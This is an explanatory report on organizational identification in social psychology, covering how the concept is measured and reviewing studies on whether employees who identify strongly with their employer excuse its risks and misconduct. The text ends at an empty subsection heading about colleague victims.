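# Organizational identification and how employees judge their own employer's risks and misconduct

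## What is organizational identification, and how is it measured?

Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by their membership in the organization they work for. The concept comes from social psychology, and management scholars began studying it widely in the late 1980s, mostly to explain why some employees stay longer, put in more effort and speak better of their employer than others do. It also matters because regulators, journalists and the public often depend on employees to notice a company's hazards and misconduct, and an employee who thinks of the company as part of who she is may not judge it the way an outsider would.

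A woman who works for a large retailer might hear her brother ask at a family dinner what she thinks of a sex discrimination lawsuit against the company. "We don't treat people like that," she says. She has no say in the company's pay or promotions and knows about the case only from the news, yet she answers as if he had asked about her own conduct. Ploeger and Bisel (2013), in *The Role of Identification in Giving Sense to Unethical Organizational Behavior*, put a scenario much like this one to 318 working adults. Her use of "we" is itself a small piece of data, because one of the field's most used questionnaires asks people whether they say "we" or "they" when they talk about their employer.

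### Where the definition comes from

Henri Tajfel and John Turner, the psychologists behind social identity theory, started from the observation that people describe themselves partly by their groups. Tajfel defined a social identity as the part of the self-concept that comes from knowing one belongs to a group, together with "the value and emotional significance attached to that membership". Almost any group can provide such an identity, and *Social identity theory*, an introductory chapter, gives the example of sports fans who become depressed after their team loses. According to the theory, people want to think well of their groups because they want to think well of themselves, and they judge a group by comparing it with others. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) describes an experiment in which psychology students saw intelligence as typical of their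 group when they compared themselves with art students, but chose creativity when the comparison was with physics students.

Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael applied the theory to the workplace in *Social identity theory and the organization* (1989), where they treated identification as a perception of oneness with a group of people. Much later work rests on that phrase, though it is rather vague. In *Organizational Images and Member Identification* (1994), Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail defined identification more precisely, as the degree to which a member defines herself by the same attributes she believes define the organization. For her to identify strongly, in their account, her identity as a member must be more prominent in her mind than her other identities, and her picture of herself must share many traits with her picture of the organization. Their example is a salesman who had moved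 to the manufacturer 3M from a small, unknown firm. He no longer had to justify his existence to customers, felt more self-assured, and enjoyed being "somebody".

Her beliefs about the company may differ from her colleagues' and the public's, and they may be wrong.

This definition doesn't require pride, either. Dutton and colleagues describe employees of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which the press had attacked for its treatment of homeless people in its bus terminal. A man who ran a road tunnel and had nothing to do with the terminal could expect questions about it at a neighborhood cookout. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, angry customers mailed cut-up, oil-soaked credit cards to the staff of Exxon's credit card center. An employee who identifies with such an organization may feel shame or embarrassment on its behalf, but the definition doesn't specify what she does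 with that feeling.

Some researchers have wanted a broader concept that includes shared values, shared goals and even loyal behavior. Ashforth and colleagues define the core of identification as seeing oneself as a member, considering the membership important, and having feelings about it. Shared values and goals usually accompany these but don't have to. They treat behavior as a probable result of identification rather than part of its definition, which seems clearly right for the questions in this report. If identification included defending the firm, the claim that identified employees defend their firm would be true by definition, and no study could test it.

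Researchers also distinguish deep identification, a lasting change in how a person sees herself, from situated identification, a passing sense of membership that a cue can set off. A laboratory experiment can produce situated identification within minutes by assigning strangers to an arbitrary group, but it fades when the session ends. Fifteen years at one company may produce the deep kind. An experiment that briefly raises identification therefore gives better evidence about cause and effect than a survey does, but it may not raise the kind of identification that the survey measures.

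### The Mael and Ashforth scale

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. The scale that Mael and Ashforth (1992) published in *Alumni and their alma mater* has six statements, including ones about saying "we" rather than "they", taking criticism of the organization as a personal insult, and feeling that its successes are one's own. Respondents typically rate their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, and the researcher averages the ratings. A higher average means stronger identification. Ploeger and Bisel's respondents averaged 3.81 out of 5, so a typical employee in that sample leaned toward agreement.

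People who agree with one of the six items tend to agree with the rest. Researchers measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 as answers become more consistent, and for which .70 is a common minimum. Ploeger and Bisel obtained .83 and cite .81 and .87 from earlier work by the scale's designers. A high alpha shows that the items measure something consistently, but not that they measure self-definition.

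Results from the scale call for some caution, for two reasons. The respondents in the 1992 article were 297 alumni of an all-male religious college, who did not depend on the institution for their livelihoods as employees do. The more serious concern is that the scale overlaps with the outcomes it is used to predict. A person who agrees that criticism of the company feels like an insult has already reported a kind of defensiveness, so a researcher who then finds that high scorers react defensively to an accusation has partly measured the same thing twice. It is hard to say how much this inflates the published correlations, but it is very unlikely to reduce them.

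### What identification is not

The concept most similar to organizational identification is organizational commitment, which means attachment to an employer and acceptance of its goals. Committed employees can still see the company as separate from themselves, whereas employees who identify with it see it as part of who they are. Van Knippenberg and Sleebos (2006), in *Organizational identification versus organizational commitment*, tested this distinction on 133 university faculty. When each measure was analyzed with the other held constant, commitment was associated with job satisfaction, feeling supported by the university and intentions about staying or leaving, while identification was associated with how much people referred to themselves through their membership. This was a single survey of one profession, but Ashforth and colleagues cite several other studies in which the two measures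 were statistically distinct.

Measures of organizational identification and commitment only partly distinguish the two. Scores are often strongly correlated, and one widely used commitment questionnaire asks whether the organization's problems feel like one's own, a question that could also appear on an identification scale. A finding about "committed" employees is therefore some evidence about employees who identify with their organization, though weaker than a direct measurement of identification.

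The woman at the dinner table shows how identification differs from job satisfaction, commitment and financial interest. She could score 4.8 on the Mael and Ashforth scale, which is high, and still dislike her job and complain to her brother about her hours and her manager. If she also feels that the company has let her down and is ready to take a better offer, her commitment is low too, although leaving would take away part of her self-image. She may own no shares, so the lawsuit can't affect her savings. If she instead scored 1.5 and held a large block of stock options, she might call the company "they" and think the accusations are probably true, but still hope it wins because a loss would cost her money. She might give the same answer at dinner in either case, so an observer would need separate measures of identification and financial interest to tell the cases apart.

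Professional identification, defining oneself by one's profession and its standards, can conflict with organizational identification. An accountant may think of herself first as an accountant and feel bound by the profession's rules on honest books independently of her employer. She can also identify strongly with both her profession and her company, and which one guides her may depend on the setting. In an experiment with schoolteachers that Ashforth and colleagues recount, teachers who expected to be compared with kindergarten educators identified more with their occupation, while those who expected to be compared with teachers from other types of school identified more with their own school.

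Employees may feel more attached to other groups at work than to their employer. Riketta and van Dick pooled earlier studies in *Foci of attachment in organizations* (2005) and found that people are on average more attached to their immediate workgroup than to the organization as a whole. In *Back to the Future* (2024), looking back on their article after 35 years, Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now give less space to the organization and more to other targets of identification, since these "often matter even more". An employee deciding whether to make a safety complaint could therefore be worried about letting down her workgroup.

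### Belief, speech, action and reporting

Writers on loyalty and misconduct often fail to distinguish between four outcomes. The first is what an employee privately believes about, for example, whether the company discriminated. The second is what she says to outsiders, such as her brother or a reporter. The third is what she does for the firm, which might be as innocent as working late on its legal response or as serious as deleting an awkward email. The fourth is whether she tells a manager or regulator about wrongdoing she knows of.

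What an employee believes, says and does about her employer's conduct can differ. She might believe the plaintiffs, tell her brother there are two sides to every story, refuse to touch the email, and report nothing. Someone else might defend the company in public and fight hard inside it for a change in pay policy. Ashforth and colleagues list several reasons why an inner attachment may not show in conduct, including competing identifications, situational constraints and the wish to make a good impression. Even within a single conversation, how intensely Ploeger and Bisel's respondents felt while answering correlated at only .15 with the number of defensive moves in their answers.

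Researchers also measure the four outcomes in different ways. They collect anonymous ratings, code what people write, ask about past or intended acts, or check whether a complaint exists. Without further evidence, they can infer little about the other outcomes from a study of one. An employee who gives an outsider a loyal answer, for example, may still see the problem.

### How to read the numbers

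Most findings in this field are correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship, with 0 meaning none. Its square is the share of variance the two have in common. *Where there is light, there is dark* (Conroy, Henle and colleagues, 2017) cites pooled correlations of .41 between identification and desirable attitudes and .29 between identification and desirable behaviors. Identification therefore shares about 17 percent of its variance with those attitudes and 8 percent with those behaviors. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of .41 means that about 63 of every 100 employees with above-average identification also have above-average attitudes, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. That is a sizable relationship by the standards of the field, though there are many exceptions.

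A standardized regression coefficient (β) gives the predicted change in an outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. Ploeger and Bisel report a β of .17 for length of service as a predictor of identification. In their sample, the standard deviation was about 12 years for service and 0.68 points for identification, so 12 more years with an employer went with a score about 0.12 points higher on the five-point scale. β equals r when there is only one predictor. When there are several, each β gives the predicted change among people who are alike on the other predictors, and R² is the share of variance that all the predictors explain together. The increase in R² when identification is added to a model shows how much variance it explains beyond the predictors already included.

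"Statistically significant" means only that chance alone would seldom produce a result so far from zero. In a sample of 318 people, a correlation of about .11 is significant by the usual standard, though it accounts for only about 1 percent of the variance.

These figures don't show what causes what. Employees who identify with their employer may come to see it as fair, employees may identify more with employers that are fair, or a cheerful temperament may raise both scores. When the same person fills in both scales in one sitting, answering habits can also increase the correlation.

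### From benefit to hazard

For most of its history, the field regarded identification as a good thing, largely because of who asked the questions and what they wanted to know. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, argued in 1911 that the interests of workers and firms should become "identical". Later scholars wanted to know what made employees cooperate, stay and do more than their contracts required, and identification was associated with all three. In 2008, Ashforth and colleagues compiled a list of outcomes that also included evaluating the organization positively and defending it. An employer would see both as benefits, but either could distort an employee's opinion of a hazard when a safety inspector needs a candid one.

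Doubts about the benefits of identification appeared early but received little attention. In 1975 Rotondi found that research and development staff who identified more strongly were less effective and less creative, a result that Ashforth and colleagues call curious. Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks gave a fuller warning in 1998. They described "over-identification", in which a person depends almost entirely on membership of the organization to meet their needs. They suggested that such a person might trust colleagues automatically, suppress doubts, see less reason to step in when something looks questionable, and act unethically on the organization's behalf. Few people tested these suggestions for some years.

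In 2017, Conroy and colleagues reviewed research on the harmful side of organizational identification. The evidence was scattered, but it linked strong identification to unethical behavior, resistance to change, lower performance, conflict with other people, negative emotions and poorer well-being. In their account, whether identification is harmful depends partly on the situation, including whether the employee faces an identity threat, meaning information that damages the group and so damages the self-image of those who identify with it. It also depends on the person, particularly her moral standards and what else she identifies with.

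## Why might identifying with an employer change what an employee believes about it?

Researchers have proposed several ways in which identification could change an employee's beliefs, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Ruth and Colin are engineers at the same chemical plant, with the same training and seven years' service each. On the Mael and Ashforth identification scale, Ruth scores 4.7 out of 5 and Colin 1.9. Both read a report that one of a reactor's two pressure sensors recorded pressure above the safe limit for six minutes the previous night, while the other recorded nothing unusual. The plant was three months late in testing both sensors. In a cover note, the plant manager writes that the first sensor was faulty and that nobody was in danger. Ruth concludes that the sensor was faulty, but Colin thinks the reactor came close to failing.

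### Identity threat

If Ruth thinks of herself as someone who works for a careful company, evidence that the company is careless also reflects on her. That is unpleasant, so she has a motive to look for faults in the evidence. She asks when anyone last calibrated the first sensor, which she would not have asked if both readings had been normal. Because she examines unwelcome evidence more closely, she needs more of it to change her mind. She may also sympathize with the people responsible. According to *Stepping into Perpetrators' Shoes*, people who identify strongly with a group have a particular motive to take the perspective of members who did harm. Ruth might therefore consider the overworked maintenance supervisor's position before that of the contractor who was standing next to the reactor.

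In its simplest form, this mechanism changes the standard of proof without changing the estimate. Both engineers might put the chance of real overpressure at 60 percent, but Colin calls anything above 50 percent a near miss, while Ruth requires 90 percent to call it that at her own plant. A double standard would be evidence of this mechanism. Given the same report about a competitor's plant, Ruth should judge it much as Colin does.

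The closest experimental evidence concerns a church rather than a company. In *A Social Identity Approach to Understanding Responses to Child Sexual Abuse Allegations*, Minto, Hornsey and colleagues (2016) gave 601 American adults a news article about a man who accused a Catholic priest of abusing him as a child. The article included the priest's defense and left his guilt uncertain. Skepticism about the allegation, measured on a seven-point scale, averaged 3.60 among Catholics, 3.19 among other Christians and 2.67 among non-Christians. Strongly identified Catholics rated the priest about 0.4 points more credible than equally identified Christians of other denominations did, but weakly identified Catholics showed no such difference. The effects were modest, with religious group accounting for under 5 percent of the variance in skepticism. Among Catholics alone, the link between identification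 and the priest's credibility fell just short of statistical significance.

Social identity theory also supports the opposite prediction. A member who disgraces the group threatens the other members' self-image, and they can protect it by condemning him, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. *Justice reactions to deviant ingroup members* reports three studies in which people leaned more toward excluding an offender when he belonged to their own group. In the largest study, a feeling of identity threat explained part of this effect. The pattern did not depend on how strongly people identified with the group. Threat alone therefore doesn't determine whether Ruth will deny wrongdoing or condemn it. She could condemn the maintenance supervisor quite easily, because the company would be better off without him. Condemning the company itself would be much harder, so denial seems likelier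 when the company is accused.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually refrain from wrongdoing because they expect to condemn themselves for it. Moral disengagement is reasoning that prevents this self-condemnation without changing the person's moral standards. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) defines the eight forms that Bandura distinguished. The examples below apply each form to the late sensor tests.

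| Mechanism | What the reasoning does | What Ruth might think |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a greater good | Patients need the drug we make, and testing would have stopped production. |
| Euphemistic labeling | Gives the act a harmless name | It was a pressure excursion. |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside a worse one | The plant down the river had an actual explosion. |
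| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the act to an authority | Head office told the plant to postpone the tests. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act across a group | Six departments signed the schedule. |
| Distortion of consequences | Minimizes the harm | Nobody was hurt. |
| Dehumanization | Treats the people at risk as unworthy of ordinary concern | They were only contractors. |
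| Attribution of blame | Makes the people at risk responsible | Anyone who works next to a reactor knows the risks. |

Moore and colleagues note that in corrupt organizations people who collude are often called "team players", and that thieves describe stealing from a large, profitable firm as a victimless crime. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) reports a coding of internal documents and public statements from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silicosis-producing industries, in which each industry used all but one of the mechanisms of moral disengagement. These documents are good evidence that businesses reason this way about harm to health, but poor evidence about identification, because their writers may have had legal and financial reasons to minimize the harm whatever they felt about the firm.

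Bandura's theory concerns a person's own conduct, and Ruth didn't postpone the tests. Applying it to her requires the further assumption that, because she counts the company as part of herself, its conduct feels partly like her own and she has some self-condemnation to avoid. Colin doesn't feel this way about the company's conduct, so he has nothing to excuse. This leads to a different prediction from the one about standards of proof. Ruth could accept that the pressure was dangerously high and still think that nobody did anything very wrong, so the two engineers would agree about what happened but disagree about blame.

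Surveys about unethical acts on the employer's behalf find a connection between identification and moral disengagement, and Chen, Chen and Sheldon found that it was stronger where employees saw more competition between firms. *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees' Behavior* (2018), which surveyed 376 workers at eleven small and medium Italian firms, concluded instead that the two operate rather independently. However, its disengagement scale had items such as whether frequent absence is acceptable because many colleagues are unproductive anyway. An employee who agrees is excusing conduct that hurts the employer, which is nearly the opposite of excusing the employer. The study is therefore little evidence on whether identification leads employees to excuse their employer's misconduct.

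### Trust

Ruth may reach a different conclusion from Colin because she believes the plant manager, even if she has no wish to protect anything. She expects people in her own group to be honest and competent, so she treats the cover note as information about the sensor, while Colin thinks a plant manager would write the same note whatever was true of the sensor.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that after reading the sensor data, both engineers think real overpressure and a faulty sensor are equally likely. Ruth believes the manager would blame the sensor 90 percent of the time if it was faulty, but only 30 percent of the time if the pressure was real. The manager's note blaming the sensor is then three times as likely if the sensor was faulty, so her probability of real overpressure drops from 50 to 25 percent. Colin believes the manager would blame the sensor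 90 percent of the time either way, so he stays at 50 percent. Both reason correctly from what they believe about the manager, and if Ruth is right about him or her, her conclusion is the better one.

If the engineers disagree only because they differ in how much they trust the manager's note, they should agree when they see only the sensor data, and Ruth should revise her opinion sharply on learning that the manager has lied in earlier notes. If she is protecting her self-image, they should still disagree in both cases.

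Some evidence suggests that identifying with a group raises people's expectations of its other members. *Effects of Ingroup Identification on Ingroup Favouritism during Fairness Norm Enforcement* describes two experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Students accepted unfair offers more readily from members of their own group than from outsiders. The difference was larger among strong identifiers, partly because they had more positive expectations of their own group. This is a little surprising, since people who expect generosity might be more annoyed by a stingy offer. The students apparently kept their good opinion of their group after a disappointing offer, at least during the game, which suggests that this kind of trust involves some forgiveness as well as prediction.

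Minto and colleagues describe a related study in which participants read reports of British soldiers abusing prisoners. Those who already thought highly of the army's morality condemned the soldiers less, particularly if they identified strongly as British. A group's reputation for morality may therefore make it harder for members to believe that the group has done wrong.

### Ambiguity

The incident report is ambiguous because two sensors gave different readings and nobody had tested either on time. Either a sensor fault or real overpressure could explain those facts, so Ruth can settle on the favorable explanation without ignoring anything in the report. When evidence is ambiguous, motives and expectations can affect a conclusion that clear facts would have settled. If this is right, the gap between the engineers should be widest when the evidence is mixed and should shrink as it becomes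 conclusive.

An experiment by van Prooijen, which Minto and colleagues describe, fits the prediction well. Dutch participants read about a Dutch or German man suspected of illegally selling tickets for a football match between the two countries. They were more lenient toward the Dutch suspect when guilt was unclear, but harsher toward him than toward the German when guilt was certain, which is another example of the black sheep effect.

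Minto and colleagues got a different result. In a second experiment with 404 people, they varied how likely it was that the priest was guilty, and Catholics remained more protective of him regardless. The two results may be compatible, since even a high likelihood of guilt is not certainty. Or clear evidence may have less effect when a group's moral standing is at stake than when the offense is selling football tickets. For Ruth, a third instrument that confirmed the high reading would probably end the argument about the pressure. It might not settle whether the plant is badly run, because that question is vaguer and leaves more room for a generous answer.

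### Glorifying a group and caring about it

These mechanisms mostly imply that stronger identification makes people less willing to see their group's faults. There is also good reason to expect the reverse, because a person can feel guilty about what a group did only if she feels she belongs to it. The people who care most about the group should therefore feel the most guilt about its wrongs. Earlier studies of guilt about a nation's past had variously found that it rose with identification, fell with it or was unrelated to it. *The Paradox of Group-Based Guilt* (Roccas, Klar and Liviatan, 2006) proposed that researchers had been mixing two kinds of identification with opposite effects. Attachment means including the group in one's self-concept, feeling emotionally tied to it and wanting to contribute to it. Glorification means believing that the group is better than others and that its members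 should respect its symbols, rules and leaders.

The researchers surveyed 216 Jewish Israeli students in early 2000, when the conflict with the Palestinians was fairly calm, and another 165 in late 2001, about a year into the second intifada. Eight items measured attachment, such as "Being Israeli is an important part of my identity", and eight measured glorification, such as "Israel is better than other nations in all respects". The students then read factual accounts of three events in which Israelis had harmed Palestinians. In one, in 1956, border police shot dead 43 residents of Kafr Qasim who were coming home after a curfew had begun. For each event, the students rated exonerating thoughts, such as that the account was too harsh or that the Arabs had brought it on themselves. They also rated their own guilt and their willingness to compensate the victims.

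| | Glorification | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with exonerating thoughts, 2000 and 2001 | .46 and .52 | .14 and .13 |
| Correlation with guilt, 2000 and 2001 | −.45 and −.54 | .09 and .03 |
| Path to exonerating thoughts with the other kind held constant | .74 | −.39 |

Attachment's simple correlations with guilt were near zero because attached students also tended to glorify Israel (the two scores correlated at .57 and .52), and glorification went with making excuses. Among students who glorified Israel equally, the more attached ones made fewer excuses and felt more guilt. In the statistical model, attachment had a direct path to guilt of .25 and an indirect path through fewer excuses of about .16 (−.39 × −.41), for a total of .41. High attachment with low glorification was not rare, since 61 of the 381 students were above the median on attachment and below it on glorification.

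After fighting resumed, the 2001 students made more excuses for the same past events than the 2000 students had, and felt less guilt, though neither attachment nor glorification differed significantly between the samples. People may therefore become more defensive when their group is under attack, even if they don't identify with it any more than before.

To test causation, Roccas and colleagues randomly assigned another 89 students to one of two writing tasks. Half listed the attributes of Israel that made them love it and value being Israeli. The other half listed attributes they would like to find in Israel in order to feel that way. The second group then reported more guilt about the treatment of Israel's Arab citizens, averaging 3.57 against 3.24, a difference of a little over 0.4 standard deviations. In a separate check with 30 students, the second task lowered glorification. A fairly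 serious weakness of the experiment is that students who listed what they wished for often wrote about social justice, including care for minorities and equal rights, just before answering questions about a minority, so the task may simply have reminded them of the problem.

These numbers don't transfer directly to companies, because an employee can resign far more easily than a citizen can change nations, and most incident reports don't describe killings. But the distinction between attachment and glorification matters for every study that uses the Mael and Ashforth scale, which gives only one score. An employee who takes criticism of the firm as a personal insult might be attached to it, glorify it, or both. Ruth's 4.7 could mean that she thinks her plant is better run than any other and that loyal staff accept what managers tell them. It could also mean that she cares what happens to the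 plant, and so may be the one who goes looking for the maintenance log. If a workforce contains both kinds of people, a weak correlation between identification and favorable judgment could hide two strong effects in opposite directions.

### Four rival explanations

Suppose a researcher surveys the whole plant and finds that employees who identify strongly with their employer judge the plant's safety more favorably. All the mechanisms above would produce that correlation, but so would several processes in which identification doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

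**Critics leave.** Dutton and colleagues expected that members who think outsiders see their organization unfavorably may eventually withdraw or quit. When critics quit, average approval rises among those who remain. Suppose the plant hires 100 engineers, half of whom think it careless, and over ten years 40 of the 50 critics quit while everyone else stays. Only 10 of the remaining 60 are critics, or 17 percent. If identification also grows with years of service, a survey that combines new hires with veterans will find that strong identifiers are less critical, even though nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, a researcher would follow people hired at the same time, measure their identification and opinions from the first week, and keep surveying those who leave.

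**Seeing wrongdoing lowers identification.** Colin may have identified strongly until he saw how the plant handled an earlier incident. Dutton and colleagues quote a newspaper report that Exxon employees were "questioning their faith in the corporate giant" after the Valdez spill. More generally, they argue that an attractive image strengthens identification, which in turn makes the image look more attractive. In the Italian survey, employees who thought that people in their company were mostly out for themselves identified with it slightly less (β = −.16). Roccas and colleagues answered the objection that causation runs in this direction by arguing that guilt would have to both reduce glorification and increase attachment, which makes little sense. Researchers who measure identification with a single score can't use that argument.

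Researchers can test whether identification changes how people respond to bad news about their organization by measuring identification first and then choosing at random who receives the news. *The Other Side of Injustice* reports two studies close to this design, in which researchers measured students' identification with their university and then varied what they learned about the fairness of its procedures. Bad news could make students who already identified with the university more willing to work on its behalf. Because the researchers measured effort, the studies don't show whether those students believed the news. Strong identifiers may also differ from other people in ways that nobody measured, and only an experiment that raises identification in a randomly chosen group can rule out those differences as the cause.

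**The same mood may affect both answers.** A cheerful temperament, or just a good day, may have raised all of Ruth's ratings. To reduce this kind of bias, the Italian survey used different response formats for different scales and two versions of the questionnaire with the scales in different orders, but the researchers acknowledged that some bias could remain. Collecting the safety judgments weeks after the identification scores would help, though a lasting temperament would still affect both. A better test is to have Ruth also judge an identical report from a competitor. General cheerfulness should make her lenient toward both plants, while identification should make her lenient only toward her own.

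**Insiders know more and are right.** Dutton and colleagues point out that employees and outsiders have different information about a company. An engineer who works with a reactor every day may have good reasons to distrust a particular sensor. But this explains differences among employees only if strong identifiers know more than their colleagues, perhaps because they attend more meetings or read more reports. Experiments like that of Minto and colleagues reduce differences in information by giving every participant the same document, but participants still bring different background knowledge. For example, a Catholic may know more than an atheist about how parishes work.

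Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy either. At Dow Corning Wright, which Dutton and colleagues discuss, top managers dealing with the controversy over silicone breast implants seemed unaware of how badly the firm's reputation had suffered. Nor is a weak identifier a neutral standard against which to measure bias. According to *Unraveling Image and Justice Concerns*, people who identify weakly with a group seem more likely to take the perspective of those it has harmed, and Colin may also simply dislike the place. (If either engineer owned a large block of shares, that would be another possible source of distortion, which Roland Bénabou's model of collective denial addresses.)

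A researcher can find out who is right by comparing their judgments with what later turns out to be true. If a technician took the first sensor apart and found it corroded, Ruth would have been correct, whatever her reasons, but one incident proves very little. If both engineers wrote down the probability of danger for each of fifty ambiguous reports before an independent inspector examined the equipment, the researcher could see whether Ruth's estimates were consistently too low or Colin's too high.

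## Do strongly identified employees excuse their employer's wrongdoing?

When a company is accused of wrongdoing, outsiders can seldom check an employee's opinion against the facts. Researchers therefore often write the accusation themselves, which lets them control the strength of the evidence, and record how people respond. In most of these studies, people who identify strongly with an organization judge it less harshly. But the differences are mostly modest, and these people rarely think the organization did nothing wrong.

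### Answering a relative's question

Ploeger and Bisel recruited 318 full-time workers through a chain of forwarded emails. Each respondent imagined a family reunion at which a cousin mentions reading online that the respondent's employer might face a class action over sex discrimination, and asks what the respondent thinks of the accusations. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions. In the ambiguous version, the respondent knew only office gossip, and nobody was certain there would be a suit. In the certain version, the respondent had read official reports and heard trusted female colleagues describe a glass ceiling, and the company had just reached a settlement. The text added that it was "quite certain" that discrimination was occurring. Respondents then typed a reply to the cousin.

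Coders gave a reply zero if it readily admitted guilt. Otherwise they counted five kinds of defensive move: praising the organization, shutting down the conversation (for instance, by telling the cousin to have another beer), denying the accusation outright, casting doubt on it, and minimizing it by saying that no company is perfect. One respondent said, roughly, that they had had no problems there themselves, that lawsuits often involve extenuating circumstances, that the company was a good one, and that it would do the right thing. This reply scored 4, because the coders counted the remark about extenuating circumstances as casting doubt and the other three as praise. Another respondent, who declined to say whether the accusations were true but added that no company is perfect, scored 1.

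Employees who identified more with the company reported more intense feelings while they answered (β = .23, or 5 percent of the variance). They also made more defensive moves, but that link was weaker (β = .14, or 2 percent). With the version of the scenario held constant, each extra point on the five-point identification scale went with 0.3 more defensive moves, compared with an average of 1.4 per reply. Employees with longer service also defended the company more (β = .16), but they didn't report significantly more intense feelings.

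The quality of the evidence mattered more than identification did. Replies averaged 1.72 defenses in the ambiguous version and 1.04 in the certain one, while the intensity of feeling was almost identical. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an employee who has heard only rumors ought to say that there are two sides to the story. More surprisingly, respondents who had read that discrimination was quite certain still averaged about one defense each. Some of those defenses may also have been fair, because the certain version mentioned that the company was spending significant money on better policies and complaint procedures, which gave respondents some grounds for predicting that it would do the right thing.

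The ambiguity explanation predicts a wider gap between strong and weak identifiers in the ambiguous version, but Ploeger and Bisel don't report whether there was one. They argue that certainty about wrongdoing does not necessarily overcome identification, but their analysis gives only an average association across both versions.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about cause and effect than its random assignment might suggest, because respondents were randomly assigned a version to read but not a level of identification. They filled in the identification questionnaire last, after writing to the cousin, and anyone who had defended their employer in that reply may have been readier to agree that they say "we" when talking about it. The version they read had little effect on their identification scores (the correlation was −.04), but writing the reply could still have affected them. Respondents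 had also read that their employer's reputation was at stake and that they felt their own might be too, which probably made everyone a little more defensive.

The larger limitation is that Ploeger and Bisel measured what people would say to a relative, and people say different things to different listeners. Burt (2014), in *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, asked 85 people with experience of financial controls to imagine an auditor interviewing them about weaknesses they knew of at their company. Some imagined an internal auditor, who works for the company, and others imagined an external one from an outside accounting firm. Both groups knew the same facts, but those who imagined an internal auditor were more willing to share them, and most of the difference came from severe weaknesses. In their comments, people described both telling an internal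 auditor about a severe weakness and keeping it from an external one as ways to protect the company. Ploeger and Bisel's respondents may likewise have thought worse of their employers than they were willing to tell a relative, and might have been franker with a colleague.

### Judging a manager who lies for the company

In a Michigan State University dissertation, *The Effect of Leaders' Pro-Organizational Unethical Behavior on Followers*, Ma (2019) randomly assigned participants to high or low identification with an imaginary employer. The 300 undergraduates were asked to imagine they had worked for three years at a retailer called Hicra Corp. Half read that the company was a good fit, that they shared their coworkers' views of its direction, and that its successes felt like their own. The rest read that it was a poor fit and that praise for the company didn't matter much to them.

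The students then learned what their manager, Alex, had done while competing for a sales contract. In one version, Alex won the contract by exaggerating the merits of Hicra's product and hiding its faults from the client. Researchers call acts that break laws or ethical norms but are meant to benefit the employer unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB). In another version, Alex took credit for subordinates' work, left early while they stayed late, and lost the contract but seemed likely to be promoted. In the third, Alex won the contract honestly. Students rated how immoral Alex's behavior was from 1 to 5.

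| What Alex did | Weak identification | Strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Misled the client and won the contract | 4.11 | 3.67 |
| Took subordinates' credit and left early | 4.11 | 4.15 |
| Won the contract through skill | 1.87 | 1.77 |

Identification softened the students' judgment only when Alex lied for the company. Strong identifiers rated that lie 0.44 points less wrong than the other students did. This difference of about 0.6 standard deviations is fairly large for this field, but the test of whether identification mattered more for one kind of behavior than another only just reached significance. Strong identifiers still thought the lie was wrong, rating it well above the middle of the scale.

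If a cheerful mood or a general trust in managers explained the leniency, the strong-identification group should have judged Alex less harshly in the credit-taking version too, and it didn't. When Ma asked the students about several possible excuses, that group agreed more that Alex's behavior served the "greater good" of the organization, and students who agreed with that judged Alex less harshly. The group was not significantly more likely to say that the rival firm deserved to lose or that taking advantage of it was no big deal. Of the eight forms of moral disengagement, then, the evidence favors moral justification. That evidence comes from a single question, however, and a student could agree that the lie benefited Hicra without approving of it.

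The experiment has limitations. The students were mostly 19 or 20, and Ma had told them how they felt about a fictional company, so they may have reported what they supposed a loyal employee would think. Strong identifiers also expected to gain more personally from what Alex did, by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, so the instructions clearly changed more than self-definition. However, Ma found no link between expected gain and moral judgment after controlling for the other explanations.

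Ma then surveyed 490 full-time employees in American sales and service jobs, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They reported how often in the past month their boss had done eight things to customers for the company's benefit, such as hiding damaging information or cutting corners on service. They also rated how immoral the boss's treatment of customers was. Among weakly identified employees (one standard deviation below average), each extra point of reported misconduct was associated with an immorality rating 0.67 points higher. Among strongly identified employees, the difference was 0.50 points, about a quarter less.

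In the same survey, employees who identified strongly with the company reported about as much misconduct by their bosses as their colleagues did; the correlation between identification and reported misconduct was .07, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that strong identifiers noticed the misconduct and believed it had happened, but minded it less. Nobody checked what the bosses had really done, however, so strong identifiers could have worked for worse bosses and overlooked some of the misconduct.

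#### When identification increases guilt

The employees in Ma's study also rated how much they identified with their boss, on a version of the same scale, and how guilty they felt about the way the boss treated customers. Employees who thought the behavior more immoral felt guiltier, and this link was about three times as strong among those who identified closely with the boss (a slope of 0.57, against 0.18 among those who did not). Shame followed the same pattern, but anger at the boss did not. Unlike anger, guilt over someone else's act seems to require some sense of being tied to that person.

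Employees who identify with their company usually identify with their boss too (the two scores correlated at .68), so the typical loyal employee has both tendencies. In Ma's statistical model, the increase in guilt was the larger of the two. Among employees who identified strongly with both the company and the boss, each extra point of misconduct was associated with 0.28 points more guilt through harsher judgment, compared with 0.12 points among those who identified weakly with both. Loyal employees may therefore excuse an act more readily than detached employees but still feel worse about it.

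Guilt was also somewhat related to later conduct. A month later, employees who had felt guiltier reported being more considerate to customers, giving more to charity and volunteering more, after allowing for how often they had done these things before. Those who had felt more ashamed reported being less considerate to customers. These results are less secure because only 255 of the 490 employees answered the second survey, and whether they answered was related to both their identification and the misconduct they had reported. These behaviours also don't include telling anyone about the misconduct, which research on whistleblowing covers separately.

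#### When the victim is a colleague

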